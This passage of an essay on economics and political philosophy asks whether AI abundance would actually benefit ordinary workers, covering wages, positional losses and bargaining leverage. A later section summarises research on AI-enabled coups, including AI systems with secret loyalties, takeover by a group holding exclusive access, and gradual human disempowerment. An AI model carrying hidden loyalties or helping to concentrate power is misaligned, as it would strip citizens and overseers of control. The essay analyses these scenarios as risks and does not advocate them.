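Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about wages in *We Won’t be Missed* (2025). He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power (compute), and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He also assumes competitive markets, where workers earn exactly what they add to output, and that doubling both labor and compute doubles output.

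As compute grows, any bottleneck task left to humans becomes so valuable that using compute for it is worthwhile, and eventually machines do at least part of every such task. In the simplest version of the model, where every task is a bottleneck, total output then becomes

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *C*),

where *Q* is the supply of compute, *C* is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. A worker is worth exactly as much as the compute she saves.

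Suppose a unit of compute produces $10,000 a year and replacing Ruth would take 5 units. She then earns $50,000 a year. Nobody would pay her more, because the compute would be cheaper, and competition prevents anyone from paying her less. If the economy has 100 workers like her and 500 units of compute, output is $10 million and workers get half. If compute grows to 500,000 units, output is about $5 billion and Ruth still earns $50,000. Labor's share falls to about 0.1%, and it approaches zero as compute grows further.

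Some work isn't essential to growth, and people may go on doing it indefinitely. Restrepo suggests live performance and hospitality as examples. But even this work can't pay more than the cost of the compute that could do it. In their *Discussion* of his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) think professional athletes may be an exception, since spectators want to watch humans struggle. If so, athletes' pay could keep rising with everyone else's wealth.

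Restrepo argues that total wages end up at least as high as they were before AGI. He imagines a small but representative group of workers leaving to live in a zone without AGI, where they could produce as much per person as people did before it existed. If that were more than they earn in the economy with AGI, total output would rise when they left. But a perfectly efficient market has already put everyone where they add the most, so their leaving can't raise output. They must therefore already earn at least as much as workers did before AGI.

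This argument is clever, but it doesn't show that every worker gains, because it compares total wages and some workers' pay falls. Suppose Ruth earns $120,000 because only people with her skills can do a certain essential task. When AGI learns the task and there is plenty of compute to run it, her pay drops at once to the $50,000 it would cost to replace her. In Restrepo's model, this happens to each group of workers when AGI learns the last of their tasks, if automation is limited by know-how rather than compute. If compute is the limit, the change is gradual, although wages still fall for a time whenever machines take over a task. Other workers may gain more than Ruth loses, but nothing in the model makes them share the gain with her.

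Restrepo also uses an unusual baseline, comparing the AGI economy with one that has no computers. Thompson and colleagues object that today's economy is already partly automated, so it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving to full automation now. They add that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

They also question whether labor and compute are the only things that limit output. Production may need rare minerals, which more work can't easily supply. Restrepo accepts that his argument then fails, because people in the zone without AGI would have to compete with everyone else for the scarce input. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, wages fall because land is scarce. Restrepo answers that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that AGI may help increase the supply of such inputs. A higher total would help people who own land,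 but someone who rents and lives on her wages would need the tax that Korinek and Stiglitz describe.

Technology alone does not determine wages in the model. Thompson and colleagues warn that if the shareholders of AI companies gain enough political power, workers may not even receive what they add to output.

In the model, compensation looks easy to afford. In the example with 500,000 units, the owners of compute receive $5 billion a year. A 1% tax on that income would raise $50 million, or $500,000 for each of the 100 workers, which is ten times their wages. Unlike land, compute can be expanded, so the tax would slow its growth somewhat, though probably not by much at such a low rate.

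### Proposals, promises and laws

Restrepo mentions two ways to share the income from compute. One is a universal income paid for by redistributing the owners' gains. The other is to treat compute as a public resource, like land, and distribute the returns widely. Alaska similarly puts part of its oil revenue into an investment fund, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Korinek and Stiglitz had earlier suggested giving workers shares in companies, so that workers would gain when the owners did. They also argued that the public has a claim to some of the profits because public money paid for much of the research behind AI.

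These are proposals, but companies have mostly offered statements of purpose, such as OpenAI's "opportunity for a meaningful share". Ruth can't sue a company for failing to deliver on that. Even a company that means its promise may find that investors or competitors make it hard to keep.

In July 2025 the United States passed a tax law that puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. The law isn't about AI, but the accounts hold shares, so the children will benefit if AI makes companies more valuable. If share prices rose a thousandfold, each deposit would become $1 million. But adults who lose their jobs get nothing from this, and neither do children born after 2028 or in other countries.

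Sharing between countries is harder. A government can tax owners who live or do business on its territory, but if the machines that replace a worker in Nairobi belong to a company in California, Kenya may have little to tax. Korinek and Stiglitz note a similar problem with trade, where a change in one country's trade barriers can create losers abroad whom only transfers between countries could compensate. Most rich countries have never met the target the United Nations set in 1970 of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. They have grown much richer since, so greater wealth has not been enough to make them meet it. The worldwide payment that Bostrom and colleagues imagine would take 5%, about seven times the UN target.

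### What a utilitarian government would do

Blaming utilitarianism for all this unpaid compensation would be unfair. A utilitarian who controlled the tax system would want Omar to actually pay Ruth, not just be able to. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard recounts how utilitarian economists such as Francis Edgeworth and Arthur Pigou used diminishing marginal utility to justify taxing the rich to help the poor, an argument he criticizes. In the example where AI gives Omar 190 units and Ruth 10, a maximizer would give them 100 each if they benefited equally from resources, and both would be better off than they were without AI.

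If AI makes some people rich and nobody compensates the rest, that is mainly evidence that the people in charge are not maximizing utility, or that they can't redistribute cheaply. It is stronger evidence against the forecast that everyone will gain than against utilitarianism.

Utilitarianism is still partly open to the objection, though, because a maximizer redistributes to raise total welfare, not to make up for losses. If AI cut a programmer's income from $150,000 to $60,000 in a country where most people live on $40,000, a maximizer would still give the next dollar to someone poorer.

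A maximizer may also have to decide whether to allow AI without being able to tax anyone. If AI would take Ruth from 50 units to 10 and Omar from 50 to 190, total welfare on the logarithmic curve falls from about 7.8 to 7.5, so the maximizer rejects AI. If Omar would get 1,900 instead, total welfare rises to about 9.9, so the maximizer allows it, although Ruth still ends up with 10 and nobody compensates her. The maximizer allows AI once Omar's share passes 250, so on this curve more wealth makes the maximizer more willing to sacrifice Ruth.

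That result depends on how quickly welfare levels off as holdings grow. If multiplying a person's holdings by *x* changes their welfare by 1 − 1/*x*, Omar can never gain more than 1 unit, while Ruth loses 4 units when her holdings fall from 50 to 10. The maximizer would then protect her however rich Omar might become.

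## Losing ground relative to others

Even if Omar pays Ruth back every dollar AI costs her, she may be worse off, because some of what she has is worth less to her when other people have more. Economists call a good positional when its value to its holder depends on how much of it others have. The British economist Fred Hirsch coined the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), in which he tried to explain why rich countries kept pursuing economic growth although its results disappointed them. He never defined the term clearly, and later writers have used it in several senses.

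### Scarce goods, useful ranks and painful comparisons

*What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal 2025) argues that Hirsch himself mainly meant goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply. His examples include old master paintings, the seashore, top jobs and "undiscovered" tourist destinations. The only house on a small bay is another such good. Ruth may want it just for the sea, without caring what anyone else owns. But if Omar and many others become a thousand times richer while she becomes twice as rich, they will outbid her.

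Hirsch thought growth would make such goods more important. Once people have enough food, clothing and shelter, they start to want a house in a quiet suburb or a job in charge of other people, and growth can't supply these to everyone. He therefore expected conflict over who gets what to return as countries grew rich, and "Hobbesian strife" to replace the harmony of a time when everyone was gaining. Drexler expects nearly the opposite. Tyssedal notes that competition for these goods is not strictly zero-sum if a town can build a few more houses without spoiling the neighborhood, a point slightly in Drexler's favor.

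Other goods are useful because of the rank they give people. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift use education as a main example. If ten applicants for three good jobs each study for two more years, the same three people get the jobs, after twenty extra years of study among the group. Free AI tutors could teach all ten far more than applicants know today, but employers would still turn seven away. Lawyers are similar, since Ruth's chances in a lawsuit against Omar depend partly on how good his lawyer is.

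Ruth may also feel worse just because she can see what Omar has. This is often envy, but not always. In Tyssedal's example, someone who has tried a better pair of headphones enjoys the old pair less, whatever anyone else is wearing. A change of attitude could in principle remove this kind of loss, and Ruth might learn not to mind Omar's yacht, but it would not get her the house on the bay.

### How someone can get richer and lose welfare

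A simple formula covers all of these losses roughly. Let Ruth's welfare be

ln(her income) − *g* × ln(average income),

where *g* measures how much other people's wealth costs her. If *g* is 0, only her own income matters. If *g* is 1, only the ratio of her income to the average matters, and growth that everyone shares equally does nobody any good.

When average income grows *A*-fold, Ruth breaks even only if her own income grows *A*^*g*-fold. For a thousandfold rise in the average, this gives:

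| *g* | How many times richer Ruth must become to break even |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 32 |
| 0.75 | 178 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

If *g* is 0.5 and Ruth becomes only twice as rich, she loses about 2.8 units of welfare. That is as bad for her as if her income had dropped from $50,000 to about $3,200 while everyone else's stayed the same.

This can happen without envy. Suppose everyone spends half their income on land in good locations, which is in fixed supply, and half on things machines can make. The price of land then rises in step with average income. If the average rises a thousandfold and Ruth's income doubles, she can buy twice as many machine-made goods but only a five-hundredth as much land. If her welfare depends equally on the logarithm of each, her loss is again 2.8 units. In this model, *g* is the share of spending on goods in fixed supply. If that share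 were a fifth, Ruth would have to become only four times richer to break even. In these terms, Hirsch predicts that *g* rises as everything else gets cheaper.

Drexler concedes that the desire for status limits shared goals. But he argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that a vast increase in resources softens the problem "to some degree", because everyone can have a high standard of living despite large differences in wealth. The formula partly supports him. If the stock grows a thousandfold and Omar takes 90% of it, Ruth's holdings grow 200-fold, and she is better off unless *g* is above about 0.77.

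But concern for status also gives Omar a stronger reason to grab. Suppose *g* is 0.5 and he and Ruth compare themselves only with each other, so that the other's holdings replace the average in the formula. An even split of the larger stock is then worth 3.45 units to him, and a successful grab is worth 4.85. If a failed grab leaves both where they started, he does better on average by grabbing than by sharing whenever his chance of success is above about 71%. Without concern for status, he needed about 92%. If *g* were 1, he would have no more reason to share the thousandfold stock than he had to share the fixed one.

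### Estimates of *g*

The size of *g* is an empirical question, and economists have tried to estimate it in several ways. One is to ask people to choose between imaginary worlds. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed 257 students, faculty and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health. A typical choice was between earning $50,000 a year while others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earn $200,000. Harvard Magazine reported that 48% chose the world in which they were poorer but ahead of everyone else.

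The second world doubles the respondent's own income and multiplies everyone else's by eight. On the formula, a person rejects this world only if *g* is above one-third, so about half the respondents answered as if *g* were at least that high. If *g* is one-third, Ruth would need to become ten times richer to keep up with a thousandfold rise in the average. But these were imaginary choices by people at one university, and some may have been thinking of house prices rather than status.

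Answers also vary with the question and the country, so there may be no single value of *g*. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, gave similar choices to a large German sample and found that people cared most about relative standing when asked about household income or their children's IQ. Shigeoka and Yamada (2016), in *Income-comparison Attitudes in the US and the UK*, found that British respondents compared incomes more than Americans did.

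Another way is to look at how happy people with rich neighbors are. *Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer 2004) used a survey that followed about 10,000 Americans from 1987–88 to 1992–94, focusing on those who were married or living with a partner. It matched their answers to average earnings in their local area, which typically had about 150,000 inhabitants. In the simplest comparison, a given percentage rise in local income went with a fall in happiness as large as the gain from the same percentage rise in a household's own income. That would put *g* at 1.

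The true figure is probably lower, because surveys measure people's own income badly and so understate its effect. After correcting for this, Luttmer found that own income mattered somewhat more than neighbors' earnings, though the difference was not statistically significant. People in richer areas also reported more money worries and more arguments with their partners about money, which are harder to explain by their using the word "happy" more strictly. The effect was stronger among people who often socialized with their neighbors, as one would expect if comparison is the cause.

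*Inequality at Work* (Card, Mas and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which nobody's pay changed. A newspaper had put the salaries of California state employees online. The economists emailed a random selection of staff and faculty at three University of California campuses about the website, then surveyed all staff and faculty there a few days later. Among the 6,411 people they analyzed, the email raised use of the site from 19% to nearly 50%. Recipients who earned less than the median in their unit became less satisfied with their pay and jobs, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the share who said they were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points. Recipients who earned more than the median did not become more satisfied.

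This is good evidence that comparison itself can hurt, because the email's recipients were chosen at random and those it made unhappy were no worse off materially. However, only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, and the drop in satisfaction was modest. The result is more troubling for the abundance argument because it was one-sided than because of its size. If people at the bottom lose more from comparison than people at the top gain, inequality lowers total welfare even when nobody's income falls. Card and colleagues also mention a contrary study in which people were no less happy after their neighbors won the lottery. People might see sudden wealth from AI as more like a lottery prize than a colleague's salary.

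### Rank, and whose income counts

The average may be the wrong thing to put in the formula. *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, 2026) analyzed life ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, from more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. Other things equal, people at the top of their country's income ranking rated their lives about one point higher than people at the bottom. Once the researchers took rank into account, absolute income had no statistically significant link with the ratings. They also found no consistent sign that the size of the gaps between incomes mattered. Someone who earns $20,000 seems to mind that two people earn more, but not whether those two earn $30,000 and $40,000 or $40,000 and $50,000.

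If this is right, Omar's fortune could grow a millionfold without making Ruth feel any worse, provided he was already ahead of her. That would help the abundance argument a lot. But growth can't raise everyone's rank, since one person moves up only when another moves down. If rank were all that mattered, AI wealth would bring no gain in this kind of well-being.

The evidence doesn't justify such a bleak conclusion. The researchers adjusted for how developed each country is, which removes many of the benefits of living in a rich one. Without those adjustments, absolute income mattered too. The link with rank also disappeared when they corrected incomes for household size. They suggest that people compare the incomes they can see. That may be true, but the result looks less solid than the headline figure. The link was about 80% smaller in the countries with the most civic engagement, so it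 seems to depend partly on how people live together.

An experiment narrowed down which comparisons matter. In *Which Reference Groups Matter and How?*, Xu, Metsälampi and colleagues (2025) invited 20,000 Finns aged 35 to 45 to guess their rank in the income distribution, and about 6,600 took part. They then told most participants their true rank in one randomly chosen group, such as their country, their occupation or people of their age. Most had guessed too low. People who learned that they ranked 10 percentage points higher in their age group than they had thought became more satisfied with their income, by about 0.11 standard deviations.

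The effects on life satisfaction were smaller, and Xu and colleagues could not detect most of them reliably. This suggests that satisfaction with income, which much of this research measures, is a poor proxy for welfare. Learning their national rank made no clear difference even to how people felt about their own position, which suggests that a trillionaire on the other side of the country would trouble Ruth less than an old classmate who happened to own the right shares.

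### Whether more money still helps

People with higher incomes are happier, well beyond the point where they have enough to live on. For *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021), Matthew Killingsworth of the University of Pennsylvania collected 1.7 million reports of how 33,391 employed American adults felt day to day. Each doubling of income went with about the same rise in well-being, for high and low earners alike, and well-being did not level off at $75,000 a year, as earlier research had suggested it would. In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth added two wealthy groups, one of 2,129 people and one of only 49, and found the wealthy substantially happier than high earners.

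*The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) uses surveys from over 150 countries between 2009 and 2019. According to the Economics Observatory, the paper estimates that a doubling of household income goes with a rise of about 0.3 points on the scale from 0 to 10. But people who earn more than their compatriots also rank above them, so comparisons within a country can't easily separate the effect of money from the effect of rank.

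Comparisons over time should do better, because growth can raise everyone's income together. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, yet countries don't necessarily get happier as they grow. Concern for relative income would explain this paradox. Another explanation is that people reinterpret the happiness scale over time, so that a 7 in 2000 described a better life than a 7 in 1950. Prati and Senik, in *Is it possible to raise national happiness?*, correct for this and find that Americans' well-being rose on a par with GDP from the 1950s to the early 2000s. If they are right, *g* is well below 1. Defenders of the paradox still see no meaningful link between long-run growth and happiness.

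For ordinary changes in income, then, *g* is probably somewhere between the extremes, but nobody can say whether the same value would hold for a thousandfold change. No district in Luttmer's data was a thousand times richer than another, and the surveys can't record such a gain. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings. At 0.3 points per doubling, someone who now rates her life at 8 would reach 11 on a scale that ends at 10. *g* could also change along the way. It would rise if people spent more and more of their money competing for seashore, as Hirsch expected. It might fall if money became so plentiful that people stopped judging one another by it, although they could well start judging one another by something else.

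### No longer being needed

A person can also lose her place at work while doing her job as well as before. Suppose Ruth is a translator whose translations are as good as they were last year, but a machine now produces better ones for almost nothing. How much other people need her depends on what they could get without her, so it can fall to nearly zero while her abilities stay the same.

Restrepo's model gives a rough measure of this. In the earlier example with 500 units of compute and 100 workers, output would halve if all the workers stayed home. With 500,000 units, it would fall by about 0.1%. Ruth earns $50,000 in both cases, so her pay would not reflect the difference.

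Excelling at something is less vulnerable to AI than being needed is, because people can choose whom to compete with. Computers have played chess better than any human for decades, and players still care about beating one another. But few people can be champions, and most get their sense of being useful from ordinary work that somebody wants done.

Losing a job does seem to do more harm than the loss of pay alone. In the 109-country data, unemployed people rated their lives about 0.58 points lower than full-time employees with the same income and rank. If doubling income adds 0.3 points, Ruth would need nearly four times her old income to make up the difference. Most governments today could not afford that, but a government in an economy a thousand times larger easily could. Yet people outside the workforce, a group that includes retirees, rated their lives about as highly as full-time employees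 did. The harm may therefore come more from wanting a job and failing to get one than from not having one.

How much people mind being out of work also depends on what others are doing. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) describes British research in which unemployment did less psychological harm to people whose partners were also out of work, or who lived in areas where many others of their sex were unemployed, even though jobs are harder to find in such areas. Couples who retire together also tend to fare better than couples who retire at different times. So if AI ended paid work for nearly everyone, each person might mind less than an unemployed person does now. But these people were comparing themselves with other people. Losing a job alongside many others when a factory closes is different from living in a world that would run just as well without any human help, and no one has yet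 been able to study life in such a world.

### The levelling-down objection

Anyone who complains about relative losses has to deal with an objection that Parfit made famous. Option X leaves Omar at 1,200 units of welfare and Ruth at 11. If a fire then destroys Omar's wealth and leaves both at 11, it harms him and helps nobody. Yet a person who values equality for its own sake has to say that the fire made things better in one way. According to the abstract of *Why Levelling Down could be Worse for Prioritarianism than for Egalitarianism*, Parfit thought it absurd to find any improvement in a change that only makes the better-off worse off. Egalitarians can deny that such a change is ever better on the whole, as Brown (2003) notes in *Giving Up Levelling Down*, but they still have to find some value in it.

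The objection works here because the figures are units of welfare, so they already include any harm Omar's wealth does to Ruth. It doesn't work against positional losses, which make her worse off in absolute terms. *More on Positional Goods* (Harry Brighouse, 2004) defines positional goods by their "absolute value" to the people who have them. Suppose *g* is 0.5, Ruth is twice as rich as before AI, and the average is a thousand times higher. A fire that cut the rise in the average to a hundredfold would raise her welfare by about 1.15 units without making her any richer.

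That is still a weak case for fires. Taxing Omar and giving Ruth the money would help her more. Levelling down also often just moves the loss to someone else. If Omar had less schooling, Ruth might get one of the three good jobs in his place, but there would still be only three.

Brighouse and Swift wrote that for positional goods we "cannot rely on growth" to improve the position of those who have less. Christopher Freiman replies in *Priority and Position* that such goods give us no robust reason to level down, and that concern for the worst off may even rule it out. This could be right. A surgeon's long education, for example, puts her ahead of Ruth in the competition for jobs, but it may also save Ruth's life.

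Some people would refuse to count distress at other people's wealth. As Luttmer recounts, the economist Martin Feldstein argued that it is a Pareto improvement if the rich get richer and nobody else gets poorer, and that only "spiteful egalitarians" would object. Luttmer accepts that there may be moral grounds for ignoring spite, but insists that the distress is real. Ignoring spite would solve only part of the problem, because a woman who can no longer afford to live near the sea isn't being spiteful if she objects.

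A utilitarian counts all of these losses. She agrees that Ruth is worse off, and she may support higher taxes on spending, since each person's extra spending makes others a little worse off. But she can't accept that Ruth's loss should block a larger gain to others.

Suppose a hundred people have equal incomes. AI makes ten of them, including Ruth, twice as rich and the other ninety about 1,111 times as rich, so the average rises a thousandfold. If *g* is 0.5, each of the ten loses 2.8 units of welfare and each of the ninety gains about 3.6. The total rises by about 293, so a maximizer that had to choose between this and no AI would choose AI. The ten are worse off than before, even though their incomes doubled, because of what the others gained. Nozick might not object, since nobody has taken anything from the ten or used them. But their loss is real, and the maximizer accepts it for the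 sake of the others.

More wealth for the ninety would make this worse. Each time their incomes rose another tenfold, each of the ten would lose another 1.15 units and each of the ninety would gain about as much, so the total would keep rising as Ruth fell further behind.

If Ruth accepted money in place of standing, repairing the loss would take little of the group's new income. About 0.3% would make each of the ten 32 times as rich as before, which is enough to break even. A maximizer that could tax the ninety would go much further and divide everything equally, but because of diminishing returns, not Ruth's loss of standing. Under this formula, dividing the same total differently doesn't change the average, so the positional loss stays the same and adds no reason to share.

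## Losing power and bargaining leverage

In the last example, about 0.3% of the group's new income would make up for what Ruth and the other nine lost, but the ten have no way to make the others pay it. Today people like Ruth can usually press their demands because they have bargaining leverage, the ability to win better terms by withholding something others need, such as labor, taxes or consent. AI could make Ruth much richer and still take away most of her leverage. She would then keep her wealth only as long as more powerful people let her.

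### What the powerful need from everyone else

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because governments need citizens to function. A state needs people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. It also needs most people to obey the law willingly, since it can't force everyone, and even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. States that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies therefore had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

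Companies depend on people in a similar way. Drago and Laine (2025) point out in *The Intelligence Curse* that Silicon Valley firms have given their engineers stock, free gourmet meals and a laundry service. The firms offer these benefits because their engineers could leave for a competitor.

Suppose Ruth's work brings Omar's company $100,000 a year and he pays her $60,000. If he tries to cut her pay, she can threaten to quit, which would cost him the $40,000 he makes from her work. Then a machine becomes available that does the same work for $20,000 a year. If Ruth quits now, Omar makes $80,000 instead of $40,000, so threatening to quit no longer protects her pay. Suppose the government also starts paying everyone $200,000 a year out of taxes on AI. Ruth's income is now more than three times what it was, even if she never works again, but neither Omar nor the government needs anything from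 her.

The same thing can happen to workers as a group. In Restrepo's model, once compute is plentiful, even a strike by every worker would hardly reduce output.

Labor also spreads leverage widely, because everyone has a brain and nobody can accumulate more than one. Ownership of capital is much more concentrated, and that of AI services even more so, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). If income comes from AI instead of work, a few people can withhold what everyone else needs.

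### How AI could replace people's cooperation

A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. It may also need fewer of them as police and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues observe that police and soldiers can refuse orders, and that a government has to avoid antagonizing the communities they come from. Machines would remove both limits if they reliably obeyed the government. AI surveillance might also let the state stop a protest before it starts. If AI drafts and interprets the laws, citizens may struggle to understand their rights.

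Bostrom and colleagues made part of this argument earlier. They wrote that automated security could let a regime survive without the support of the public or even wider elites, so its members could keep more of the country's output for themselves. They also worry about consent. Ruth's right to refuse would do very little to protect her from a "super-persuader", an AI skilled enough to talk almost anyone into almost any deal. They suggest that her agreement might count only if a qualified AI adviser had helped her.

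Leverage could also disappear suddenly. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that anyone who seizes a country today needs many people to cooperate, and describes three ways AI could remove that need. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him. Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Or a small group could get sole access to the most capable systems and use them to plan and carry out a takeover. None of this requires anyone to become poorer first, so a coup could happen during an economic boom.

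Paying people a share of the wealth doesn't fully solve the problem. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it can make people more dependent on the state. The government needed Ruth to be productive when she paid taxes on her wages. If she lives on a government payment instead, the government can use it to influence her, even if the payment leaves her better off than she was before AI.

### Whether anyone would stay in charge

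Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people keep a lot of wealth but lose influence relative to AI systems, which make more and more of the decisions. They compare this with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose art has flourished with modern tools while their communities remain marginal within modern states. In the worse outcome, AI systems outbid humans for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

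They think this could happen to all of humanity, including today's elites, even if no AI system sets out to seize power. Companies and states that hand more decisions to AI would outcompete those that don't. A growing AI economy could then influence politics and culture in ways that speed up the process.

Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power. In a reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that humans will still own capital when wages disappear, and that AI can invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among copies could push those wages down, or governments could tax them heavily. He also asks why a few dozen political leaders and company heads, with truthful AI advisers to warn them, would compete so hard that they all lost control. He guesses that humanity as a whole is about ten times less likely to lose power this way, even while AI systems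 do what their developers intend, than to suffer either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI systems that don't.

This is a good reply on behalf of the few dozen, but it offers Ruth little comfort. Davidson agrees that most people could lose their influence while a few owners and officials keep theirs. He also argues that giving decisions to trustworthy AI could be good, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. He may be right, but people would still need a way to take the decisions back if the AI proved less trustworthy than they thought.

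In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires both that people lose meaningful influence and that they have no realistic way to regain it. People in that condition could still be numerous and prosperous, and they could keep formal authority after losing real influence. The British government still acts in the king's name, for example, although the king decides very little.

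Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk and thinks AI could instead bring superabundance and unprecedented freedom. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stopped while humans still had to do some essential task, the people who could do it might have more leverage than any workers in history, because they could halt an enormous economy. Everyone else would then depend on those workers to use their leverage generously.

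AI could also give ordinary people new ways to exert influence. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) suggests that AI agents could help citizens' groups draft policies, run campaigns and bargain with one another, provided that access to good agents is widespread. Better organization would make votes and boycotts more effective. It would help strikes less, because an employer who doesn't need the workers can ignore even a well-organized strike.

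### The comparison with oil states

Countries that rely on oil income give some idea of how governments behave when they don't depend on their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states, because their income resembles a landlord's rent. Drago and Laine argue that such governments have little reason to invest in schools or businesses, and expect AI to create the same incentives almost everywhere.

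Their best evidence is a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was still ruled by the autocrat who had taken power in the 1970s. In Oman, public services expanded rapidly, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, most people stayed very poor, and the death rate fell only from 263 to 109.

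Resource income alone doesn't determine how a government treats its people. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share wealth when they have to in order to stay in power, and that threats of revolt pushed Oman's ruler to build a welfare state. If they are right, Omanis had leverage, but it came from the threat of revolt rather than from their work. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who becomes generous out of fear can return to repression when the fear passes. They expect AI to end that fear sooner, since surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt hopeless.

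Norway is a more hopeful example. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, and its people are among the best off in the world. But Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already quite democratic did not. Many countries leading in AI are democracies too, so Norway may be a better guide for them than Equatorial Guinea.

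Norway is still an imperfect guide, because only about 30% of its government's revenue comes from oil, compared with about 75% in Saudi Arabia. It also needs Norwegians to teach, police and run the country. No oil state has ever been able to do without people, so we can't learn from them what a government would do if it could. Drago and Laine expect governments that rely on AI to behave worse than oil states, partly because AI won't run out as oil does, so rulers will have less reason to develop other industries.

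### Whether voters could enforce the promise

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, think such warnings underestimate democracy. They draw on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which a rich elite faces a poor majority that might revolt. When revolt looks likely, the elite offers to share its wealth. But the poor know the elite will stop paying once the threat of revolt passes, so they may revolt anyway. The elite can make its promise believable by giving the poor the vote, because voters then set the taxes and can be disenfranchised only by broad consent or a coup.

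The model explains why a right to vote on taxes is worth more than a promise from the rich. But the model's elite gives up power because it fears revolt, and a government with automated security might not need to fear one. That government would have no reason to extend the vote, and where people already have the vote, an AI-enabled coup could take that right away.

Goldstein and Salib answer that new technology might also make powerful weapons available to ordinary citizens, giving leaders more to fear than they have now. That safeguard would be dangerous, since a weapon that can frighten a government can also kill Ruth. Goldstein and Salib add that AI agents may have their own goals and could come into conflict with leaders. Poor AI agents might then press for taxes and transfers, but they wouldn't necessarily want any of the money to go to humans.

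Their objection to the oil comparison is more convincing. The economist Hazem Beblawi, who helped develop the idea of a rentier state, used the term for states that live on income that comes from abroad and that few citizens help to earn. A government that taxes AI companies at home depends instead on their owners, who could refuse to pay or shut down production. But Ruth has none of this leverage because, unlike Omar, she doesn't own an AI company.

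Goldstein and Salib reply that ownership may matter less than it seems as long as elections work. If one company owned all the AI, voters could take its wealth or regulate it heavily. Generous payments would also spread ownership by letting ordinary people buy shares, and would keep them the main customers for what AI produces. All this depends on the company being unable to control elections. But Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

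Human votes could lose their value if digital minds can vote too. Goldstein and Salib warn that whoever bought the most computing power could then create the most voters. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even without such manipulation, ordinary democratic principles would entitle a digital majority to decide who gets payments and what property rights people have. Goldstein and Salib suggest limiting AI systems' share of the vote, or denying the vote to AI systems that merely do what a particular person wants.

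### An income that someone can cancel

Suppose Ruth receives $200,000 a year, but each year there is a 5% chance that the payer will cancel the payments for good before she gets that year's money. Her chance of receiving all of the next 30 payments is 0.95^30, or about 21%. On average, she would receive about 15 of them.

Whether she should prefer a smaller income that nobody can cancel depends on how much she would have left if the larger one were cancelled. Suppose she would have $5,000 a year, and that her welfare each year is the logarithm of her income. Leaving savings aside, a secure income of about $31,000 would then be as good for her as the insecure $200,000, even though the insecure income averages about $102,000 a year. If she could go back to a job that paid $50,000, the secure income would have to be about $100,000 to be as good. An insecure payment is therefore most dangerous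 to people who couldn't earn a living if they lost it, and AI may put many people in that position.

Raising an insecure income is a poor substitute for making it secure. If the payer raised Ruth's income tenfold to $2 million, with the same 5% risk and the same $5,000 to fall back on, her new income would be worth as much to her as a secure income of about $98,000, only about three times as much as before. If welfare levels off faster, so that an income of *x* times $5,000 adds 1 − 1/*x* to welfare, then a secure $10,000 is better than an insecure income of any size. Security therefore matters most under the curve that most favors the abundance argument.

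Ruth could protect herself by saving, if whoever cancelled her income left her savings alone. She could also ask for property instead of payments. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) mentions proposals for universal basic capital, which would give every citizen an ownership stake. In most countries it is harder to take someone's shares than to cut a benefit, but her shares would be safe only as long as courts and police protected them. Someone who loses her savings today can still work, but in a fully automated economy she might have nothing to fall back on.

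*Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax the use of AI models before they lose the incentive to do so. People could use the leverage they have now to win rights that are hard to take back. A future government could still repeal those rights, but doing so would be harder and more visible than never granting them.

### When promises cost almost nothing to keep

A defender of the abundance argument can answer that 5% is too pessimistic, because a rich enough payer would have little reason to cancel. If the world economy were a thousand times its 2017 size, paying everyone $40,000 a year would take less than 0.4% of output. If that cut the yearly chance of cancellation to 0.1%, Ruth would have about a 97% chance of receiving all 30 payments.

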